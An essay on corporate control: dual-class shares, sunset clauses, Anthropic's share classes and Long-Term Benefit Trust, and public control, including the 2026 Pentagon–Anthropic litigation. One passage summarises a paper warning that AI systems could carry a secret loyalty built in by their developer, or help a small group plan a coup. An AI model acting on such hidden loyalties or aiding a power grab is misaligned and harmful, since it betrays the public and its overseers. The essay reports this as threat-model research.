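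Ordinary chief executives often own even less, but shareholders can dismiss them. A majority owner is safe from dismissal, but he bears most of any loss. A controller with 5 percent faces neither constraint. Bebchuk and Kastiel concede that a founder with nearly all his wealth in one company may be too cautious for shareholders who own hundreds of companies, and that selling some of his shares could make him bolder. But they think the disadvantages of a small stake outweigh this advantage.

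Shareholders also cannot count on a founder to give up control when it starts to hurt the company. Suppose the company would be worth $10 billion more if every share had one vote. A founder who owns 5 percent of the company would gain $500 million from the change. If he values control at $1 billion, he will refuse. The other shareholders could easily afford to compensate him, but they would have to agree on a price, and large special payments to controlling shareholders tend to attract lawsuits.

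### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends the founder's extra votes after a set time or after an event such as his death, his departure, or a fall in his stake below some minimum. Bebchuk and Kastiel want every dual-class company to have a time limit of perhaps ten or fifteen years. Shareholders with no ties to the founder could vote to extend it, so a founder who was still doing well could keep control by persuading them.

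Clauses that depend on an event can do little to limit a founder's control. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, had shares with seventy votes each. Zynga's clause was to take effect when its high-vote shares fell below 10 percent of the total vote. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that Pincus could reduce his stake to 0.15 percent of the company before that happened. Facebook's abandoned plan would have kept the new structure only while Zuckerberg had an active leadership role. That condition deals with a founder who loses interest, but not with a controller who stays too long, as Redstone did.

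A founder could object that a time limit on her control brings back the pressure she wanted to escape. If she faces a vote in year ten, a project that pays off in year twelve becomes risky to pursue in year eight. This is a real drawback, but by the time of the vote investors will have seen how her earlier projects turned out. They will be better placed than when the company listed to judge whether her unexplained convictions deserve more money.

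### How shareholders have done

Researchers have mostly tested the argument about patience, using share prices and returns. Page's other argument, that founders will look after the public, is much harder to test this way.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) used a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 to separate the effect of insiders' claim on profit from the effect of their votes. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profit, and less when they had more of the votes. The critics would predict this, but as Goshen and Hamdani note, insiders at these companies had on average about 40 percent of the claim on profit, far more than the founders who worry Bebchuk and Kastiel most.

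The company's age seems to matter too. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compares dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from 1980 to 2019, using Tobin's *Q*, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the year they listed, dual-class companies had a *Q* 14 percent higher on average than their matches. The premium was larger where founders still helped to run the company, especially younger founders. It then shrank, and about seven to nine years after listing the average dual-class company began to trade at a discount.

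The valuation fell more sharply at companies where the gap between insiders' voting power and their financial stake had widened. Even so, only about a fifth of dual-class companies switched to a single class of shares within ten years. Cremers and colleagues think their results support letting shareholders vote on the structure after seven years.

Those results concern how highly investors value a company at a given moment. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, instead calculated how much investors made by buying shares. The figures are average three-year returns, starting from the first day's closing price, for companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2024. The period is shorter for the most recent listings. The last column of the table compares each group with established companies of similar size and ratio of market value to book value.

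| Type of listing | Companies | Average return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

The best evidence for founder control suggests that people who bought technology shares with weaker voting rights did well, at least for three years. Outside technology, dual-class shares made little difference.

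The technology figure is less reliable than it looks, however. Google's shares roughly quintupled in their first three years, which alone adds more than a point to an average over 309 companies. A handful of similar successes could account for a good part of the 19 points. The two groups of technology companies also listed at different times. By Ritter's yearly counts, 43 percent of the dual-class companies listed between 2015 and 2021, compared with fewer than 7 percent of the single-class ones. Comparing each company with similar companies over the same period corrects for the general state of the market, but it may miss conditions that particularly affected new technology companies. Three years is also too short to see the decline that Cremers and colleagues found.

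### Better companies or better control?

Dual-class companies could have higher valuations when they list even if founder control had no effect on how well companies do. Investors compete hardest for shares in the most promising companies, so the founders of those companies can insist on ten votes a share, while founders with weaker prospects have to accept one. The valuation advantage would then disappear as the excitement wore off. Cremers and colleagues found roughly this pattern, and they acknowledge that this explanation fits their results.

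Ritter's returns seem harder to explain in this way. If everybody could see that a company was promising, its price on the first day should have reflected that, and buyers should have earned an ordinary return afterwards. The shares could beat that return only if the company did better than investors expected. Goshen and Hamdani think founders know things about their companies that investors can't verify, which could explain the surprise. But a founder who privately knows that her company will do well also has the strongest reason to keep control, so her shareholders might have earned the same return if she had given it up.

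Gompers and colleagues tried to address the problem by using factors that predict whether a company has dual-class shares but should not otherwise affect its value. Their estimates stayed similar but became statistically weaker.

*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) uses 52 years of American data to study companies that changed their share structure after listing. It compares the change at companies that switched with the change over the same period at companies that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes any lasting difference in quality between the two groups. After companies adopted dual-class shares, their valuations rose and later declined, while their innovative output rose and stayed higher. Companies that went back to a single class showed corresponding effects.

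This is stronger evidence that control itself matters, though companies choose when to switch and may do so just as their prospects are changing. The effects were concentrated in industries where people must invest heavily in things useful only to their own company. The theory predicts this, because a founder will hesitate to make such investments if shareholders can remove her before she benefits from them. But Kim and colleagues also found that older dual-class companies adjusted their investment less to the opportunities available, as one would expect of an entrenched founder.

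The evidence leans toward founder control for young technology companies and against keeping it indefinitely. Higher innovation alongside falling valuations is hard for both supporters and critics of founder control to explain. Shareholders may be paying for inventions that mostly benefit other people or that aren't worth much to anyone.

### Investors who object and buy anyway

The New York Stock Exchange banned dual-class companies for about sixty years, until the mid-1980s. Large investors have never liked them. The fund managers Vanguard and Fidelity both favor votes in proportion to ownership. According to *The Control Risk Premium*, in 2011 the California pension fund CalPERS called dual-class shares a "corruption of the governance system".

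For a while, the companies that compile stock market indexes looked like more effective opponents. An index fund has to buy whatever is in its index, so a company left out of the S&P 500 loses a large group of automatic buyers. In 2017, after Snap sold shares with no votes to the public, S&P Dow Jones stopped admitting companies with several share classes to that index, though existing members could stay. Its rival FTSE Russell began requiring that public shareholders have at least 5 percent of the votes. But S&P Dow Jones dropped its ban in 2023.

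Stock exchanges have a similar problem, since a founder who dislikes one exchange's rules can go to another. The Chinese company Alibaba listed in New York in 2014 because Hong Kong would not accept its control structure, and Hong Kong relaxed its rules four years later. Ritter counted 3 dual-class companies among 61 American technology listings in 2004, the year Google listed, and 15 among 31 in 2025.

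Investors could refuse to buy shares in founder-controlled companies, so those who buy may think the founders are worth the risk. But they may also buy because no single fund wants to miss the next Google by holding out alone.

In a convincing test, the timing of a founder's loss of control would not depend on her current prospects. Sunset clauses with fixed dates come close, because the founder agrees to the date years before anyone knows how the company will be doing. Researchers could compare companies whose clauses have just expired with similar companies whose clauses have several years left. Share prices will have adjusted beforehand because the dates are known, so it would be more informative to look at which projects the companies cancel, whether shareholders replace the founder, and how profits develop afterwards. Fifty-six technology companies listed with dual-class shares in 2021,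 and any that accepted limits of seven or ten years will reach them in 2028 or 2031.

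## The case for independent guardians of a public mission

Investors and founders both gain when the company they control earns more. Supporters of mission guardians think this is a reason not to leave either group in charge of products that could badly hurt people outside the company. They would give the deciding vote to people who can easily turn down profit because they have no financial stake in the company.

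### Harm larger than the company

Friedman, like Bebchuk and Tallarita, would leave such harm to the government, which can tax or penalize it until hurting outsiders is no longer profitable. This works for a polluted river, but less well when the harm is so large that the company could never pay for it.

Suppose an AI developer worth $1.5 trillion has finished a new model. Releasing it now would earn $20 billion more than testing it for another six months, but would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs other people $50 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so an early release would leave society $30 billion worse off on average. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Even if a court took the whole company to pay the victims, the shareholders' expected loss would be $1.5 billion, so they would gain $18.5 billion on average.

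A shareholder who cared about strangers might still vote to wait, as Hart and Zingales would hope, but only if she counted each dollar of uncompensated harm as more than about 38 cents of her own profit. These figures don't account for investors who own shares in every large company, who would be more cautious because a disaster would hurt their other holdings too. Most of the harm would still fall on people who own few shares or none.

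A regulator could forbid the early release if it knew about the danger in time. But the company's own staff usually understand the risks of a new technology first, and legislatures can take years to pass a law. Guardians within the company's structure could act much sooner.

Independence removes one reason for guardians to choose badly, but that doesn't show they will choose well. If the real chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $500 million, so insisting on the delay would waste $19.5 billion, and the guardians would also lose nothing by that mistake.

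Restraint may also achieve little if customers move to a rival with a similar model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) took Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company would not slow AI development by itself. A month later, however, Anthropic delayed training its next model.

### Foundations that want the profit

Foundations have controlled some successful companies for generations. One controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, with about 28 percent of the shares and 77 percent of the votes. A trust that supports a school for children from poor families has about four-fifths of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker. In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that those owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer.

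These foundations depend on dividends, however, so they want the company to make money. When Novo Nordisk lost ground to an American rival in weight-loss drugs, its foundation demanded faster changes to the board, as an impatient investor might have done. In October 2025 the chairman and six other directors announced they would leave.

Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company in 2002 because the school their trust supported depended too heavily on a single stock. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered about $12.5 billion. Townspeople protested, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, and the trustees dropped it. The trustees were looking after the school, as the trust required, so a public official had to defend the town's interests.

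Guardians who can override profit are much rarer. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had them: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Novo Nordisk's success is weak evidence about these companies, because its foundation has seldom had to choose between its purpose and its income. OpenAI is a mixed case, because the foundation that appoints its directors also owns a large part of it. Anthropic is the clearest example of a company with independent guardians, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on profit.

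### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the public sale closed the next day at 1.127 billion shares, after the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares. The whole sale was worth about $94 billion at $83 a share. Zinner reports that seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

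The people and companies who provided this money received very little control. Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its first public description of the listing.

| Class | Main holders | General vote | Claim on profit | Special power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | 49.9% between them | Yes | None |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
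| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | No | Votes on a few specified matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most other questions that come before shareholders.

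### A tenth of the shares and most of the votes

Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so together they own about 1.68 billion. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the founders own about a tenth, though the new shares sold in the listing may bring this closer to 9 percent. At the offer price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion.

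The founders' Class A shares give them votes on top of the 50.1 percent. Amazon, Google and the public benefit fund hold about a third of the company in nonvoting Class N shares, so the founders own roughly a seventh of the Class A shares. That gives them another 7 percent of the general vote, for a total of about 57 percent if they vote together.

Ordinary dual-class shares with ten votes each would also have given Anthropic's seven founders a majority of the vote at first. But each founder has pledged to donate 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company. With ten votes a share they would then have about 17 percent of the vote, but the Class F share will still give them 50.1 percent.

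Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about controllers with small stakes would then apply. Giving up a dollar of Anthropic's profit would cost the founders only 2 cents. Someone who wants the company to put safety first might welcome that, but the founders could also spend its money on anything else they liked at the same low cost to themselves.

The founders decide how the Class F share votes only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders in effect decide. Suppose three founders favor a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70 percent of the Class A votes are in favor. Then 70 percent of the Class F votes also count in favor.

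The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, Class A shareholders will control the general vote and elect three directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms. Shareholders will therefore be unable to replace all of their directors in a single year. The trust's share has no expiry date.

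### Who wins which vote

The board has to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The founders can then approve or block it without any other shareholder's support. But the trust's four directors can block it before that vote, so a merger needs the consent of both groups.

The trust's four directors can outvote the other three on the board if they vote together, but they don't have to follow the trustees' instructions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who disliked a plan to release a model would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and new directors might need months to learn enough to challenge the executives.

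The trust also does not fully control its majority of board seats. Zinner reports that filling one of its four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven alone. If that seat stayed empty, the board could split three to three. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is one of the founders, would then break the tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

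The board had already been evenly divided for much of 2026, though for a different reason. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, Anthropic announced in April that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down in May, which left three directors on each side. The trust had still not filled the seat in early October, according to loops. For more than four months, it had given up the majority that was supposed to be its main power, though apparently nobody forced it to.

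The hardest dispute between the trust and the founders would be over whether to keep Amodei as chief executive. Boards normally decide this by simple majority, so unless Anthropic's rules require more, the trust's four directors could dismiss him against the founders' wishes. He would probably remain a director, because the founders' votes fill three seats. The founders could not remove the trust's directors through the general vote, and the trust could not take away the founders' share.

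This probably wouldn't settle the matter, since the staff might refuse to work for the winner, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Anthropic has also given its employees a formal role through the Class E shares. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. So the trust may win a dispute with the founders, but probably not if the staff side with them.

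### Whether investors can still remove the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article by lawyers who had helped to design the trust, described it as a modest experiment. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it allowed a sufficiently large majority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

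This safeguard worried people who wanted a strong trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. The required majority did rise, reaching 85 percent of the voting power on one of the available routes by late 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* read the charter as also requiring 75 percent of the board to support an amendment to its provisions on the trust. On a full board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the trust's four.

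Jesse Fried, a law professor who co-wrote the paper on the Ben & Jerry's risk, liked the override. He told Gioino in June 2026 that trustees who could lose their positions would back off if investors strongly objected to their plans. This was the main reason he and Reiter thought Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's.

Anthropic changed its charter in September, and loops found that the new version had no provision letting stockholders overrule the trust. He also found that the trust's share could become an ordinary share only with the trust's consent. He assumed that a large majority of stockholders could still dissolve the trust under its governing agreement, which was not public in early October.

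The listing then changed who could assemble such a majority. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so all other shareholders together can't reach half of it, let alone 85 percent. A rule that counted only Class A votes would change this, but neither the charter that loops read nor the filing's description of the share classes includes one. Investors therefore can no longer use the override by themselves. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees now hold something like that power instead.

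This weakens Fried's case for Anthropic. He wanted investors to be able to restrain the trustees because investors bear the losses from an overzealous decision. Founders and employees would bear some of those losses too, since they own shares. But they also run the company the trust is meant to supervise, so they are a poor choice to decide when the trustees have gone too far.

### Trustees who choose one another

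The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Zinner reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. People who buy Anthropic's shares, use its products or might be harmed by them have no vote on appointments. Trustees serve one-year terms and may be reappointed indefinitely.

The current trustees are accomplished people from several fields (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve. Stubbs, who joined in October, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

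Critics' first complaint about this group is that it lacks expertise in AI safety. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it planned to have trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, security, policy and social enterprise. Kingston wrote in mid-2026 that the trust seemed well equipped to think about foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to think about humans losing control of AI. He noted, however, that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Mowshowitz, writing after Stubbs joined, called the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

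Guardians need to judge whether a danger is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Trustees who can't do so must rely on the company's executives, who have an interest in the answer. Generalists may still be good at choosing directors, which is the trust's main job, but then those directors need the expertise to judge risks. At the time of the filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

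The second complaint is that the trustees answer to nobody. Investors can vote out a director at an ordinary company, and voters can remove a government, but only the other trustees decide whether to reappoint a trustee. Many of the rules that bind the trustees were also not public. As late as October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

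Supporters of the trust can reply that if the guardians answered to other people, those people would become the real guardians. If investors could dismiss the trustees at will, the trustees would hesitate to make decisions that cost investors money. Universities, hospitals and charities often let their boards choose their own successors for a similar reason. Anthropic's trustees also have limited ways to do damage, because they can't run the company or spend its money, and the directors they elect owe the same fiduciary duties as other directors. According to a 2023 description of the trust by lawyers, the company, and stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, could also go to court to enforce the trust agreement.

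These replies work better against the fear of reckless trustees than against the fear of passive ones. A trustee who never objects will rarely face a lawsuit, and her colleagues may be glad to reappoint her. The rules also don't prevent trustees from taking jobs at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who hope for such a job have a financial stake that the trust was supposed to exclude, though Cuéllar's move doesn't mean he was too gentle with Anthropic. Banning trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave would remove much of this conflict of interest with few drawbacks.

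Publishing the trust agreement and the trustees' reasons for choosing directors would also help. Outsiders still could not dismiss anyone, but they could tell whether the trust was doing anything.

### Founders who outvote everyone else

Other critics think the founders have too much power and the trust too little. The founders have their 50.1 percent, and two of them, a brother and sister, are the chief executive and the chair of the board. The chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president and sits on its nominating and governance committee, which learns in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint. KSL notes that Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows this. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

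Anthropic defends the arrangement in the filing by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is the usual argument for founder control, with the mission in place of long-term profit, and it has the same weakness, which is that people can change. The structure provides some protection against that. No founder can use the Class F share alone, its votes pass to the ordinary shareholders in a deadlock, and the founders can't elect a majority of the board even when all seven agree.

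The founders' votes may also protect the trust. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without extra votes, the founders' modest stakes would have given them limited influence after the listing. Outside investors could then have elected three directors, and might have used the general vote to press for changes that made the trust's work harder. With the Class F share, those investors would first need the support of at least some of the founders.

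That protection lasts only while the founders and the trust agree. If they disagreed, the trustees would want support from shareholders who could vote independently, but there would be too few to affect the outcome. The general argument for guardians is that people with money at stake should not make the final decision. It would be odd to exempt seven people who each had about $20 billion at the time of the listing, even if they intend to give most of it away.

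Investors were willing to buy on these terms. Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised nearly $120 billion in the public and private sales, and Zinner reports the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading. Buyers might have paid more for shares with real voting power, and many may doubt that the trust will ever refuse anything valuable. But Anthropic has shown that a company can have mission guardians and raise enormous sums from outside investors, at least while it is growing fast.

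Raising money brings pressures that share classes can't block. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. The roughly $117 billion that the company kept from the sales covers the first year. After that, it will depend heavily on revenue from its models, so directors who wanted to hold back a lucrative model would have to find another way to meet these commitments.

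## The case for public control of powerful technology companies

Supporters of public control object that Anthropic's trustees, founders and investors all selected themselves, and that a person who loses her job to an AI model has no part in choosing any of them. The trustees choose one another, the founders arranged a majority of the vote for themselves, and the investors bought their stakes.

Friedman objected to executives acting for a public that never chose them. His objection applies at least as well to mission guardians, who may have to decide how much risk of catastrophe other people should bear.

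Every company affects outsiders, but the democratic argument for public control gets stronger as the possible harm becomes larger, harder to avoid and less covered by existing law. A bakery's neighbors have little claim to elect its manager, because they can buy bread elsewhere and the law already limits what the bakery can do to them.

### Who steers technology

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technology has no fixed direction, and that the powerful people who choose one often mistake their own interests for everybody's. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal without locks, insisted on doing the same in Panama despite the mountains. His reputation kept French savers investing until the company collapsed in 1889. By then about 22,000 people had died, mostly of disease. The laborers had no power to stop the project, although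 investors could have done so by withholding their money.

Acemoglu and Johnson also doubt that the gains from new machines reach workers automatically. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Wages caught up later, as workers organized and won political rights, and as new industries created new kinds of work. It is hard to say how much each contributed, so the history supports public pressure on technology but does not prove that such pressure was decisive.

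Such pressure requires a government that can resist the owners. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters gives a reason to doubt that a government can do so in *Oligarchy* (2011). He defines oligarchs as people who can use enormous personal fortunes to defend their wealth and position. Where the state doesn't protect property, oligarchs have to rule or keep armies. In the United States, courts and police protect their property, so they can leave most of government to others and pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep their taxes low. This kind of oligarchy can coexist with free elections.

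A technology founder's fortune is mostly shares in one company, so he has a personal reason to resist any law that would reduce the company's value. Winters's theory is less helpful when rich people's interests differ, as they do on AI safety rules that might hurt one developer more than another.

Even a very rich person who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could remove this limit. AI systems that could do these jobs might openly obey one leader, or have a secret loyalty that their developer built in before selling them to an army. A small group with sole access to the most capable models could also use them to plan a coup and attack computer systems. The paper names both company executives and heads of state as possible culprits. This is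 a forecast, but it gives the public a reason to care who controls an AI developer even if its products are useful and safe.

### Rules from outside the company

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former Delaware chief justice, advises directors on AI, suggesting for example that they set up a specialist committee and learn how the company makes money from it. But he expects outside regulation to achieve more, because large investors press for quick returns and competitors who cut corners gain an advantage. He compares this to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half.

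He also rejects the idea that shareholders get only what is left after everyone else has been paid. Companies that sold tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline paid out profits for years, and many shareholders got back more than they had invested, while the victims never got full compensation.

The table compares six ways for public authorities to bind the person who controls a company.

| Instrument | What it does | What still depends on the controller's goodwill |
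|---|---|---|
| Liability | Makes the company pay its victims | Nothing, if a court can trace the harm and the company can pay |
| Licensing | Forbids a release until an agency approves it | Telling the agency what the company knows |
| Mandatory audits | Give outsiders access to the company's records and systems | Acting on the findings, unless the law attaches a penalty |
| Antitrust | Blocks a merger or forces the sale of a business | Nothing, once a court has ordered it |
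| Public or worker directors | Give outsiders information and a vote on the board | Almost everything, if he chooses most of the other directors |
| Taxes on great wealth | Take part of his fortune, usually making him sell shares | Nothing, unless he can move himself or his assets out of reach |

Strine would begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes, however careful it was. Companies might later earn a defense by proving that their systems were safe and more reliable than human judgment alone. To stop them from using thinly funded subsidiaries to avoid liability, he would let claims pass up the chain of ownership to a company that can pay and, if necessary, to its individual investors.

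This would work well for harms that a company can afford. It works less well in the earlier example, where releasing early earns $20 billion but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 trillion disaster. If victims could collect $10 trillion from the investors as well as the company's $1.5 trillion, the owners' expected loss would rise from $1.5 billion to $11.5 billion, so releasing early would still be profitable. Waiting would become the cheaper choice only if victims could collect more than $20 trillion.

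Licensing doesn't have this problem, because the agency acts before the harm and the company's wealth is irrelevant. American drug companies, for example, need approval before they sell a new drug. But the agency has to understand the product, and a slow or expensive process can protect large companies from small competitors. The European Union's AI Act, which Strine praises, mostly requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and report risks rather than wait for permission.

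An audit by itself only produces information. It restrains a company's controller if he can lose a license over a bad result or his victims can use it in court. The company shouldn't choose the auditor, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Promises to accept audits, such as the ones six companies made to the White House in 2026, are weaker still, because a company can withdraw them.

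Antitrust law limits how much one person controls but does not dictate how they run it. In November 2025, however, a federal judge refused to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that it had no monopoly because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. Breaking up a company may also leave its owner rich. John D. Rockefeller grew richer after the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, because he held shares in each of the pieces and their prices rose. In AI, more competitors could also mean more pressure to release models early.

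German law gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees, but the chair, whom shareholders can in effect choose, breaks ties. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested a weaker rule in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform then exempted new companies but not existing ones, so the three economists could compare companies founded just before and just after it. Those with worker directors invested more, so opponents were apparently wrong to fear that such directors would scare away capital, but wages were about the same. In any case, employees who own shares in the AI developer they work for would represent the public poorly.

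A government's power to veto specific decisions can matter more than a board seat. In 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president appoint one director and block certain plant closings. Public officials can also bargain for influence when a company needs their consent, as they did in OpenAI's restructuring. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the restructuring came with a memorandum that gives California's attorney general continuing oversight.

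Wealth taxes would loosen a founder's control only slowly. Suppose he owns 13 percent of a company in ten-vote shares, everybody else has one-vote shares, and he pays a 2 percent annual tax by selling stock. His stake would fall below the 9.1 percent he needs for a majority only after eighteen years. Anthropic's founders would not lose their majority at all, because they hold it through the Class F share. The better argument for such taxes is that they leave founders with less money to spend on politics. (California put a tax on billionaires to a vote in 2026.)

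Strine would ban company donations to partisan committees and require a supermajority of shareholders to approve a plan for any other political spending. In *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Michael Siebecker favors restricting companies' constitutional right to political speech, because AI lets them manipulate opinion in ways that are hard to detect.

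The shareholder vote Strine proposes would do little at a founder-controlled company. At SpaceX, Musk could meet a two-thirds requirement alone. To work at such companies, the rule would need to count only minority shareholders' votes, and founders would still be free to spend their own money.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious objection to public control is that officials may use powers meant for public safety to reward allies, punish critics or get hold of the technology themselves. In 2026 the US government gave critics of public control two examples, both involving Anthropic.

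American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission to use it "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The restrictions were only terms in a contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut it off.

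On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

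Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, his under secretary and the author of the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here."

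Challenges under the two statutes Hegseth had relied on go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, which officials attributed largely to the company's statements in the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could have switched to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do.

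The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1.

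The two judges in the majority read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" or "deny" the use of a product, whatever the motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at people who use deception to subvert a system. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor who enforces terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

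The statute in the California case concerns what an "adversary" may do, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but not punish companies for unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Even before the appeals ruling, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

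On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

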